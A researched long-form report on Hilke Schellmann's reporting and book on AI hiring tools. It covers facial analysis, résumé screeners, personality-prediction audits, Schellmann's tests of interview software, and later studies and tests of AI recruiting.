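# Hilke Schellmann's investigations of AI hiring tools and The Algorithm

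## How Schellmann came to investigate hiring software, 2017 to 2020

Hilke Schellmann is an investigative reporter and an associate professor of journalism at New York University. Since 2018 she has reported on software that employers use to monitor their staff and on AI hiring tools, which score, rank or reject job applicants using patterns learned from data. Her book *The Algorithm* (January 2024) brings that work together. For the book, she tried out products herself and, according to Quartz, spoke with more than 200 people, including employment lawyers, psychologists, recruiters, applicants and the companies that build and sell the tools. She worked in documentary film before she took up the subject. Her NYU faculty page lists *Outlawed in Pakistan*, which won an Emmy, and an investigation of student loans for VICE on HBO.

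### The first reporting

In late 2017, Schellmann took a Lyft to Union Station after a conference in Washington, DC, and asked the driver how he was doing. He told her he'd had a strange day. He had applied for a job as a baggage handler at a local airport, and a "robot" had interviewed him by phone. As Schellmann retold it on the Masters of Scale podcast episode *How AI is shaping the job market*, a pre-recorded voice had asked him three questions. She had never heard of such a thing, and by her own account she more or less forgot about it until she attended an AI conference at NYU a few months later.

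In April 2018 Schellmann went to her first trade conference for human-resources technology, where HireVue, a Utah company that sells video interviews, presented software that analysed applicants' facial movements and tone of voice to work out how well they matched a role. "It seemed like magic," she told Quartz. She told Publishers Weekly that she had hired people and knew it was hard, so she was impressed by a machine that had apparently solved the problem and wanted to know how it made its calculations. She became less impressed as she talked to more vendors and applicants, and concluded that the facial scores had no scientific basis.

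Her first piece on the subject, a video titled "Artificial Intelligence: The Robots Are Now Hiring", appeared in The Wall Street Journal in September 2018. The Journal's summary, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, covers robot avatars that interview candidates, programs that scan résumés for keywords, and DeepSense, a firm that searched people's social media accounts for personality traits, with or without their knowledge. Over the following months, Schellmann also covered deepfakes, facial recognition and police use of AI for the paper. She returned to hiring in January 2020 with an article on how job interviews would change over the next decade and a podcast episode that she hosted, reported and produced.

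### What employers were buying, and why

Job boards had made it possible to apply for work in seconds, and employers felt overwhelmed. Schellmann said on Masters of Scale that Google receives about 3 million applications a year, IBM 5 million résumés, and Goldman Sachs more than 220,000 applications for a single summer internship programme. Software also cut costs. If a program picks 50 of 1,000 applicants, recruiters have 950 fewer people to interview.

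Vendors also promised less bias, and the promise had some basis. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) cites decades of experiments in which employers discriminated against women and ethnic minorities, with little sign of improvement over 25 years. In a related argument, Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, told SHRM, the association for human-resources managers, that a retailer interviewing thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops can't give them all the same interview by hand, but software can.

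Schellmann accepts much of this. She thinks human recruiters are poor judges and that hiring probably needs some technological help. But she found good evidence for the savings and very little that the tools lead to better hires or less bias. She said on Masters of Scale that nobody has run long-term studies comparing the tools with human recruiters. Without such studies, it is also hard to say that the tools are worse.

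Her reporting deals mainly with four kinds of product:

- Résumé screeners score or rank résumés, often by comparing them with those of current employees. Some produce a match score, a percentage that says how closely an applicant fits the profile the employer set.
- In a one-way video interview the applicant records answers to preset questions with no human present. Software may then score the recording, but often people do. Target told the Associated Press that its own staff watched the videos, O'Brien (2021), in *Want a job?*, reported.
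- Game-based tests infer abilities or character from play. In one, the applicant pumps up a virtual balloon; in another that Schellmann tried, she had to hit the space bar as fast as possible.
- Personality prediction takes a résumé or a social media profile and turns it into scores for traits such as extraversion, without the applicant answering a single question.

Personality tests in hiring were disputed long before software began to predict personality. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), which Schellmann co-wrote, recounts that a 1965 review found little evidence that such tests predicted job performance, and that later surveys agreed. Personnel managers kept using the tests anyway. Psychologists became more accepting of them in the 1990s, when the "Big Five" model of personality gained ground, but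 the dispute never ended.

### How a tool learns from current employees

With a résumé screener, the employer picks out employees it considers successful and gives their résumés to the vendor. The software finds words and other features that are more common in those résumés than in a comparison group, and gives each one a weight. It scores each applicant by adding up the weights of the features in their résumé, and recruiters call the applicants with the highest scores.

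This procedure doesn't distinguish features that help someone do the job from features that are merely common among favoured employees. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 of 200 favoured employees have the first name Thomas, against 2 of 200 others. The name is five times as frequent in the favoured group, so the software awards points for it. Schellmann learned of a real screener that favoured people called Thomas. *The Algorithm* makes the same point about video, in a passage quoted by the careers site Ask The Headhunter. If most high performers in the recordings have brown hair, an unsupervised algorithm could choose only people with brown hair.

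Sex and race influence hiring tools in the same way. Amazon built a résumé tool that compared applicants with its mostly male technical workforce, but abandoned it after the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's soccer club. Deleting names and pronouns doesn't solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies for the deleted information. For example, one screener in Schellmann's later reporting gave more points for baseball than for softball.

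A proxy can also be a good predictor. Walmart's former heads of recruitment told Schellmann that they wanted to hire people who would stay longer, and a survey had shown that employees with a friend or acquaintance at the store did. A pilot test confirmed this. But when they broke the results down by race, they found that mostly Asian American applicants had such contacts, while African American applicants did not. The criterion would have selected people likely to stay longer, but it would also have shut out Black applicants. The employer's own judgment of who is "successful" isn't neutral either. Schellmann notes that performance reviews tend to underrate women, people of color and people with disabilities who achieve the same results as white men.

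### Validity, reliability and the four-fifths rule

Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure, or predicts performance in the job. A test of spoken English lacks validity if it gives good marks to someone speaking German, as one did when Schellmann later tried it. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by US regulators in 1978, set out how employers can demonstrate validity. Raghavan and colleagues list three accepted forms of evidence. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with results at work, such as sales. Content validity means that the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying characteristic the job requires, such as leadership.

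Reliability is the consistency of a test's results when nothing relevant has changed. Someone who takes the same test on Monday and again on Thursday should get roughly the same score. Psychologists usually express this as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Many accept 0.80, but for tests used to make decisions about individuals, Rhea and colleagues cite a stricter standard of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. A test must be reliable to be valid, because a score that changes unpredictably can't be measuring a steady ability, but reliability alone doesn't make a test useful. Software that recorded hair color could give the same result every time, and an employer would still learn nothing about the applicant's work.

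The four-fifths rule, also from the Guidelines, flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a screener passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the screener fails. It would have needed to pass at least 48 women. Failing doesn't settle a lawsuit. The employer can answer that the procedure is valid and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that another procedure would have served the same purpose with less harm at little extra cost.

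The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so a tool can pass it and still choose no better than chance. If a lottery replaced the screener in the example and passed 60 men and 60 women at random, the ratio would be a perfect 1.00. If half the applicants in each group would do well in the job, the lottery would on average pass 30 good and 30 poor candidates from each hundred, the same mix that applied. Schellmann told Publishers Weekly that employers should drop any tool that does worse than a random number generator, but the four-fifths rule can't identify such tools. It can also flag a test that works. Raghavan and colleagues note that cognitive tests have some power to predict performance, yet often disadvantage minority candidates who would do the job equally well.

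Vendors published little that would help a buyer judge validity. Raghavan and colleagues went through the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019 and found no validation information at all for 13 of them. Two more claimed to have validated their tests, and only three described any evidence. HireVue was one of three vendors that referred to the four-fifths rule, and its site had nothing on validation. (The survey covered public websites only, so vendors may well have shown more to their clients.)

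The Guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda listed November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 as the projected effective date.

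### Reading faces

HireVue's facial analysis, the feature that had first impressed Schellmann, also drew the most criticism. The system analysed facial movements, word choice and voice, and ranked applicants by an "employability" score, according to a 2019 Washington Post article excerpted by WBUR (2019). The facial movements included smiling and furrowing one's brow. HireVue said they made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score, according to *In re HireVue*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, about the complaint it filed with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

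Software meant to read emotions or character must infer a state of mind from facial movements, and then job performance from that state of mind. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues rejected the first inference, writing, in a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile." Merve Hickok, a former human-resources executive who lectures on AI ethics, told SHRM that expressions also change with culture, context and disability, and that applicants can fake them.

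Some later evidence gives the idea more support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The researchers could predict the average emotional experience from the average facial response with high accuracy, and facial movements largely meant the same thing across cultures. But expressions varied a great deal between individuals, which matters in hiring because employers score individuals.

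A vendor could also ignore emotions and check whether certain facial movements correlate with good job performance. HireVue's description of its method was closer to this approach. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told SHRM that the company had found such a correlation in certain customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. This claim of criterion validity could be true, but it needs published evidence because a correlation found in one group of employees may be another case of the brown-hair problem. Hickok said that nobody had ever independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of job success.

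Schellmann compares the practice with physiognomy, the reading of character from the face, and phrenology, which judged character and ability from the size and shape of the skull. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) make the same criticism in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, and name HireVue. They trace one objection back to the Greek physician Galen, that physiognomists collected associations between looks and character without ever finding a cause. The parallel is inexact because HireVue scored movements, whereas a 1778 definition they quote limits physiognomy to fixed features and excludes passing signs of emotion. But both practices infer inner qualities from outward appearance with no established mechanism linking the two.

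The best evidence on the other side concerns fixed features. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to extract personality scores from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The scores predicted school rank, pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. So a face can carry information about a person's career, but this doesn't show that it carries information about their ability. Pay and promotion depend partly on how other people react to a face, and an employer who selected on such scores could be repeating those reactions. The researchers warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the averages of people who resemble them.

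HireVue announced on January 12, 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its new assessments; SHRM dates the change to March 2020. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, wrote that software had become much better at analysing language and that visual data no longer added significant predictive power. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% in roles with a lot of customer contact. Parker said the gain wasn't worth it given people's concerns about bias, but the company did not concede that the method was unscientific.

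The earlier 10% to 30% was the weight of facial movements in the score, while those numbers measure their contribution to accuracy. The figures could both be right, since they measure different things and may describe different versions of the software. But if both were true of the same model, facial movements changed applicants' rankings while adding almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. Zuloaga explained to SHRM that people's words and faces usually agree, which would make the facial data mostly redundant.

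According to Parker, only about 20% of HireVue's customers used automated scoring, so the change affected fewer applicants than the publicity might suggest. In June 2021, O'Brien was still describing the face-scanning tool as being phased out. HireVue continued to score the content of applicants' answers, and its models still gave a little weight to pauses and tone of voice.

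## Testing interview and personality software, 2020 to 2022

Interview software that doesn't analyze faces still has to process speech. Schellmann, who has a slight German accent, wondered how it handled people with stronger accents or a speech disability. Vendors assured her that if the software couldn't decipher an applicant's speech, the employer would get an error message and a human could take over. In 2021 she and Sheridan Wall tried two products for MIT Technology Review. According to NYU Journalism's *In Machines We Trust* page, their article was one of four they wrote to accompany the magazine's podcast of that name.

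### An interview in German

MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* recounts how the two reporters first posed as an employer. They uploaded a fake posting for an office administrator and researcher to MyInterview, which sells one-way video interviews, and to Curious Thing, which interviews applicants by phone. For MyInterview, they ranked the characteristics they wanted in a candidate, such as attention to detail, and picked the interview questions. For Curious Thing, they chose traits including humility, adaptability and resilience. Schellmann then applied for the job, and the reporters could see the scores through the employer's account.

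Schellmann first answered Curious Thing's interview questions honestly in English, and the software rated her English competency at 8.5 out of 9. When it asked the same questions in a second interview, she answered each one by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The software rated her English at 6 out of 9, and it gave her the same score when she repeated the interview.

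MyInterview gave candidates a score for how well they matched the job rather than for their English. Schellmann read the same Wikipedia entry aloud in German and got a 73% match, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

The Curious Thing result is the easier one to interpret. Someone who hasn't spoken a word of English has shown no competence in it, so a 6 is wrong. The score did drop by 2.5 points, so the software detected some difference, and the second 6 suggests that it was reliable, at least on this input, even though the score wasn't valid. Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". But the software only needed to detect that the speech wasn't English.

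MyInterview's software had transcribed the German as English words, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with the company, said the algorithm had inferred personality traits from Schellmann's voice instead of scoring the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of industrial-organizational psychology at Rice University, objected, "We really can't use intonation as data for hiring." He added that personality is hard to infer from open-ended answers, which is why many personality tests make people choose from fixed options.

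The promised error message did exist, and Schellmann said on the *Leading People* podcast episode "Could AI Be Screening Out the Talent You Need?" that silence triggered it. Her graduate students who spoke other languages got results similar to hers in German. The safeguard therefore seems to have caught missing speech but not unintelligible speech, which she had been asking about.

In another one-way video interview, Schellmann answered every question with "I love teamwork", including questions about her experience and where she saw herself in five years. She varied her intonation and expected an error message or a score near zero. She told TED Radio Hour's *How companies use AI to choose who gets hired and fired* (2025) that she got "pretty good scores" instead. This result is much vaguer than the German ones, but it is harder to dismiss on the grounds that the vendor hadn't prepared for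 the language.

Other reporters found similar problems. In February 2021 Bavarian Public Broadcasting reported that software from Retorio, a German company, assessed people differently when they changed the video background or wore glasses. Retorio's co-founder answered that the tool was meant to assist human recruiters and wasn't an automatic filter.

### What one absurd answer can prove

Schellmann said in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024) that her tests "aren't exactly comprehensive or academic". They can still be enough to refute some claims. If a vendor says that unintelligible speech always produces an error message, one gibberish transcript with a 73% match shows that the claim is false.

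But the same test can't measure a tool's error rate. Hardly anyone answers an English job interview in German, and a tool could fail this test while ranking ordinary applicants sensibly. For example, a tool that gave everyone 60 points for talking steadily and up to 40 more for the quality of their answers would give at least 60 to someone reading Wikipedia aloud, yet it might still rank the better of two English-speaking candidates first. To measure the error rate, a tester would need a representative sample of real applicants and a trustworthy independent judgment of each, and would count how often the tool disagreed with those judgments.

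The German test was a stand-in for applicants with accents and speech disabilities. Schellmann said on Leading People that she later worked with computer scientists to test those groups directly, and that they found algorithms unfairly treated people with accents and people with one particular speech disability. She also said that the technology was getting better overall.

### Two profiles, two personalities

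Schellmann ran another informal test with Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an industrial-organizational psychologist whom she describes as an AI enthusiast. They gave personality-prediction tools their own LinkedIn and Twitter profiles. She told Welcome to the Jungle that one tool predicted almost opposite personalities for each of them depending on which site's profile it used. Personality change over months or years would not explain the difference, because the profiles described them at the same time.

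Two people are a small sample, and perhaps they really do write like different people on the two sites. Schellmann examined the same question with many more people in an audit she co-wrote with data scientists, a sociologist and an industrial psychologist (Rhea et al.). It covered Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Both score people on DiSC, a model with four traits: Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness (Humantic AI calls the last one Calculativeness). Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. The company behind DiSC advises against using it to screen applicants.

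The audit tested stability, meaning whether small changes in a system's input change its output only slightly. The team recruited 94 graduate students in computing, data science and engineering at NYU; 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. For each comparison, the researchers prepared two versions of the same person's material that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature that should not matter, such as the file format. They ran both versions through the software and compared the scores.

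To compare them they used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the participants on a trait twice, once for each version, and measures how well the two rankings agree. If no scores are tied, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $d_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s two ranks. Suppose (the example is invented) that five applicants rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when they submit PDFs and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 when they submit plain text. Four people have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. The team held both products to the stricter standard for decisions about individuals, at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

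Rank correlation does not detect a consistent shift in scores. If every LinkedIn profile scored two points higher than the matching résumé, the correlation would still be 1, but an employer comparing one applicant's profile with another's résumé would give the first applicant a two-point advantage. The researchers therefore also tested whether one version tended to score higher. They found several such shifts in Humantic AI and none in Crystal.

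| What differed between the two versions | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| LinkedIn address in the résumé or not | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | identical | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

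Each range runs from the least stable trait to the most stable. Some of the results are good. Crystal gave the same résumé exactly the same scores a month later. Humantic AI's scores hardly differed between PDF and Word files, and its scores for Twitter accounts didn't change over seven to nine months. The low correlations between older and newer LinkedIn profiles are harder to judge, since people may have rewritten their profiles in the meantime.

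### Twice as steady in PDF

In the comparison of PDFs with plain text, two of Crystal's four traits, Dominance and Influence, fell below 0.90. Steadiness was highest, at 0.918. Even so, two participants scored around 30 on Steadiness with plain text and around 60 with a PDF, and two others' scores moved about as far in the opposite direction.

Crystal's four scores always add up to 100. When Steadiness rises from 30 to 60, the other three traits together must fall from 70 to 40, so the software describes a very different person. If an employer shortlisted everyone with a Steadiness score above 50, the first two participants would get through only with a PDF and the other two only with plain text. No applicant could know which format to choose. The jumps are probably related to how Crystal's scores cluster. Nobody in the sample scored between 40 and 50 on Steadiness, so a small change in the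 input could push someone across the gap. The correlation for the whole group was above the minimum despite the jumps in these four people's scores.

(There is a small hole in this comparison. Crystal scored the PDFs four months before the plain text, and the team had checked that its results were reproducible over only one month. An update to the software could explain some of the difference.)

### The email address that replaced a résumé

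Humantic AI's worst results occurred because the software permanently linked email addresses to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers noticed that a résumé containing a LinkedIn address often got exactly the same personality profile as the LinkedIn page. They suspected that the software was ignoring the résumé, so they submitted their own documents with an email address and a LinkedIn address, followed by PDFs that were blank except for the email address. These PDFs got the same personality scores as the earlier documents.

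The link also worked in reverse. The team changed the LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI also linked one participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference. Its opt-out form didn't seem to work.

This complicates the comparison of résumés with LinkedIn profiles, because 57 of the 84 original résumés in it contained some form of LinkedIn address. For the other 27, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297. A negative correlation means that people who ranked high on a trait based on their résumés tended to rank low on it based on their LinkedIn profiles.

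Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could be considered valid for high-stakes decisions. The comparison of sources supports this much better than the comparison of file formats. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If we treat the correlations as reliabilities, Crystal's 0.822 for Dominance across file formats leaves a ceiling of about 0.91, which is hardly crippling. Its 0.233 for the same trait across sources leaves a ceiling of about 0.48. (Résumés might be a much better source than LinkedIn profiles, or the reverse. But both vendors let employers compare scores from the two directly.)

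The sample was also narrow, consisting of students in similar fields. Small changes in score reorder similar people more easily, so a more varied group might have produced higher correlations, although employers usually compare applicants with similar backgrounds. The team didn't test the products' match scores or follow anyone into a job, so the audit doesn't show how many people lost an interview because of an unstable score. The team also couldn't rule out that Humantic AI changed its software during the audit. After a week, the company discovered what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined so that they could stay independent.

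### Interviewers built on language models

The interview tools of 2021 predate the language models that now conduct and score many interviews. A current model would very likely detect that MyInterview's transcript was nonsense, so I would not expect a well-built product today to produce the German result.

 Whether a particular vendor's product would catch it depends on how the vendor built it.

Vendors and careers advisers now say that a candidate's words count most. A careers blog at the University of Bath tells students that video interviews mostly measure what they say, not how they say it. It says the software compares answers with standard descriptions of good and poor ones, and that someone who only says they "like working in a team" scores lower than someone who explains why. If so, the answer "I love teamwork" should now score poorly. TestGorilla (2025), a vendor that launched AI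 video interviews in October 2025, likewise promises to score answers against criteria written by experts. It also advertises a written reason for every score and validation on more than 21,000 responses. These are the company's own claims, and a plausible written reason doesn't prove that the score was based on it.

Scoring only words would answer Oswald's objection to intonation, but words also carry information about background. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), researchers had language models rate transcripts of video interviews with Indian and British job seekers, both anonymously and with altered identities. A gap between the two countries' applicants remained after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region, according to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025). The researchers attributed the gap to differences in language use, so the way an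 applicant talks may act as another proxy.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested this more directly with hedging, which means softening statements with phrases like "I think". All the models tested were biased against it. About half showed no significant bias on accent markers, but the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed the strongest bias. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

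Researchers are still studying stability. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), from November, examines whether an interview contains enough evidence for an automated decision and whether that decision is stable. Its synthetic interviews, scoring criteria and code are public, so outsiders can rerun the tests without posing as employers.

### A field experiment with 67,000 applications

Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle that she would love to compare AI-based hiring with traditional methods over several years, but that no company had agreed to do it with her. The closest study to this so far is an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, which the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls "unusually direct outcome evidence".

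*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent combined speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. After the interview, applicants took a language and analytical test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and made the hiring decision.

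In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be employed there a month later.

The retention figure covers everyone who applied, so it rises whenever the firm hires more people. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the advantage shrinks to 6%, and that group includes people who never started work. Of those who started, 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group were still there after a month, which is 82% in both. (The Chicago Booth magazine article *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies the 6% to people who had started the job, but these counts don't support that.) So the AI interviews led to more hires, and to a larger share of people who accepted offers starting work, but didn't make starters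 stay longer. This is still a good result for the firm, since it hired more people and they didn't leave any sooner. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the hired workers' productivity didn't decline.

The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for the recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel think it drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters may also have been more generous towards interviews they hadn't conducted. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored those slightly higher, while relying less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire.

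The experiment doesn't contradict Schellmann's results, because it tested AI that interviewed applicants, while she had tested AI that evaluated them. A PSG recruiter would presumably have noticed an applicant reading Wikipedia in German. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs at one firm, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis.

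Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI over a human, perhaps because they could do the interview whenever they wanted. When the researchers assigned applicants to the AI without asking, 5% of the interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* argues that employers can come to use the choice of interviewer as a signal, to the disadvantage of less experienced applicants.

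## What The Algorithm reported about screening and monitoring, 2024

Besides Schellmann's tests of interview software, *The Algorithm* covers software that scores résumés before any interview and software that employers use on their employees. Much of the evidence on these other tools comes from the lawyers, auditors and workers among the more than 200 people she interviewed.

According to Knight Science Journalism (2024), Schellmann argues that hiring algorithms share the flaws of the people who build them and can magnify the bias in hiring decisions. Publishers Weekly put her question more bluntly, as whether AI is "way dumber than we think". That is a charge of low validity, which is separate from the charge of unfairness.

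She doesn't want companies to go back to purely human hiring. On TED Radio Hour she said that a recruiter who went to the same college as an applicant sees that person differently, and that it's very hard to train such bias out of people. Recruiters also mistake confidence for competence. What worries her more about software is scale. A prejudiced manager can harm only the applicants that manager sees, while an algorithm can repeat one mistake on every résumé a large company receives. (The same is true of improvements, though. If a tool is less biased than the managers it replaces, using it on everyone helps more people.)

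Reviewers mostly liked the book. Its British publisher, Hurst (2024), advertises it with a line from the New York Times calling it "the best available case study" of AI in human-resources departments. The philosopher Evan Selinger had more reservations. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), written for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called the book a "wake-up call" but set aside its coverage of workplace surveillance and health data as familiar. The book cites a proposal that regulators license hiring tools before vendors can sell them, which he thought was impractical because vendors keep updating their models.

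Selinger's review gives more of Schellmann's scores from MyInterview, the video-interview product she had tested in German. Her serious answers got an 83% match, and answers suited to a journalism job got 82%. Repeating "I love teamwork" got 71%. A graduate student who read the Wikipedia entry in Chinese got 80%, and an AI-generated voice got 79%. The serious answers scored highest, but only three points above the Chinese Wikipedia reading.

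### Words that earn points

Schellmann's most striking examples of bad résumé screening come from specialists who examined the tools. An employment lawyer found a screener that added points for "baseball" and deducted them for "softball". Another specialist found one that favoured people called Thomas. John Scott, chief operating officer of the consulting firm APTMetrics, found a tool that treated "Canada" as a predictor of success, which could mean discrimination by national origin. Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer whom Quartz describes as a whistleblower, found "Africa" and "African American" among the variables in another.

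Scott looked at five résumé screeners and found problems in all of them. Willner found problematic variables in about a quarter of the tools he examined. Schellmann also told Welcome to the Jungle about a lawyer who evaluated a tool during a pilot. The vendor built several models, but all of them passed too few women to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

It's hard to turn these counts into a failure rate. Scott and Willner put their names to their findings, but outsiders can't check them because most of the tools are unnamed. The tools also weren't a random sample. They may be worse than average if employers call in auditors when they already suspect a problem, or better if the employers who pay for audits are more careful about what they buy. Even if Scott's five had been a random sample, five failures out of five would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as about 55%, at the usual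 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The two men may also have meant different things by a problem, given the gap between "all" and "about a quarter".

Willner also told her that vendors had never discovered the bias themselves, and that it came to light only when a client brought in an outside auditor. Willner would rarely hear about a problem that a vendor had fixed before selling the tool, so this is weaker evidence against vendors' own checks than it seems. Still, some of those checks clearly missed variables that anyone reading a list of them would have questioned. The examples show that such screeners existed, but not how much weight "Canada" or "Africa" carried or how many people lost an interview because of it.

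### The same CV, ten times

*Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026 by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, reports newer tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to the *Technical Annex* (2026), the group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a Legal Officer and ten for a Technologist. Two staff members wrote CVs based on their real work histories, and each sent the same CV to all ten listings for one role. They then repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from their previous jobs and the full text of the advertisement.

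Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the identical Legal Officer applications and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the identical Technologist applications. Manatal was more consistent with the ordinary CVs, giving eight of the ten Technologist applications a 28% match, but it scored the same ChatGPT CV once at 55% and once at 78%. When the testers added a requirement for proficiency in any one of six languages, a Legal Officer candidate's score on Manatal rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV didn't mention any language qualifications.

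Both platforms rated the ChatGPT CVs higher, even though the testers had left obvious gaps in them. The Technologist's CV had placeholder text where the degree and university should have been. Talenteria's highest score for a ChatGPT CV was 3.67 points above its lowest for a human-written one, but comparing these extremes exaggerates the typical difference.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of tailoring, because ChatGPT had seen the advertisement, while the human-written CVs were bare lists of education and jobs. Talenteria (2026) replied that its software doesn't favour AI writing as such, and that a CV tailored to the job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. This is plausible, and Privacy International itself suggested keyword matching. Testing it would require a human-written CV tailored just as closely to the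 advertisement. If Talenteria is right, that isn't very reassuring for employers, since a CV with no degree on it can beat an honest one by repeating the advertisement.

Talenteria also pointed out that human reviewers can judge the same CV differently. Privacy International accepted this but replied that people can at least explain their reasoning. Both platforms produced written summaries, but neither showed how it had turned a CV into a score. A fairer way to test Talenteria's point would be to have recruiters score the same CVs several times, some weeks apart, and compare the spread of their scores with the software's.

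The results support Schellmann's wider claim that employers are buying unreliable tools. They don't confirm the findings about "baseball" or "Africa", because Privacy International didn't test for bias by sex or race. Talenteria also uses different technology, OpenAI's language models, so its scores need not depend on what a company's current employees have in common. The tests involved only two people's CVs and models from the GPT-4 generation. Talenteria has since moved to the GPT-5 family and now extracts more specific criteria from each job description. These changes may well have helped, but the company gave no figures showing that its scores have become steadier.

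### Who rejects the applicant

The effect of a 1.73-point swing depends on how the employer uses the score. Schellmann reported that one school district automatically rejected applicants who scored below 33%. Vendors say that their tools never reject anyone, which can be true in a narrow sense because the vendor supplies the score and the employer chooses the cutoff, but the distinction makes no difference to the applicant.

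Talenteria likewise says that employers shouldn't use its product as the sole basis for a rejection. But the trial version let Privacy International set a rule that would send every application scoring below 6 to the "Reject" folder. Two of the ten identical Legal Officer applications fell below that line and the rest did not. (The rule itself then malfunctioned. Talenteria left both of those applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. It rejected two Technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with exactly the same score.)

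Selinger cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives said their hiring tools screen out qualified candidates. The figure shows that these executives were willing to accept the losses in return for lower costs. Any filter rejects some qualified candidates, including a recruiter reading 500 résumés, so the study doesn't establish that software is worse.

### LinkedIn's job matching

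Software can also narrow the pool of candidates before anyone applies. In *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (MIT Technology Review, June 2021), Schellmann and Sheridan Wall reported on the recommendation engines that job sites use to match people with openings. LinkedIn had found that its own engine referred more men than women for open roles, even though the engine didn't use names, age, gender or race.

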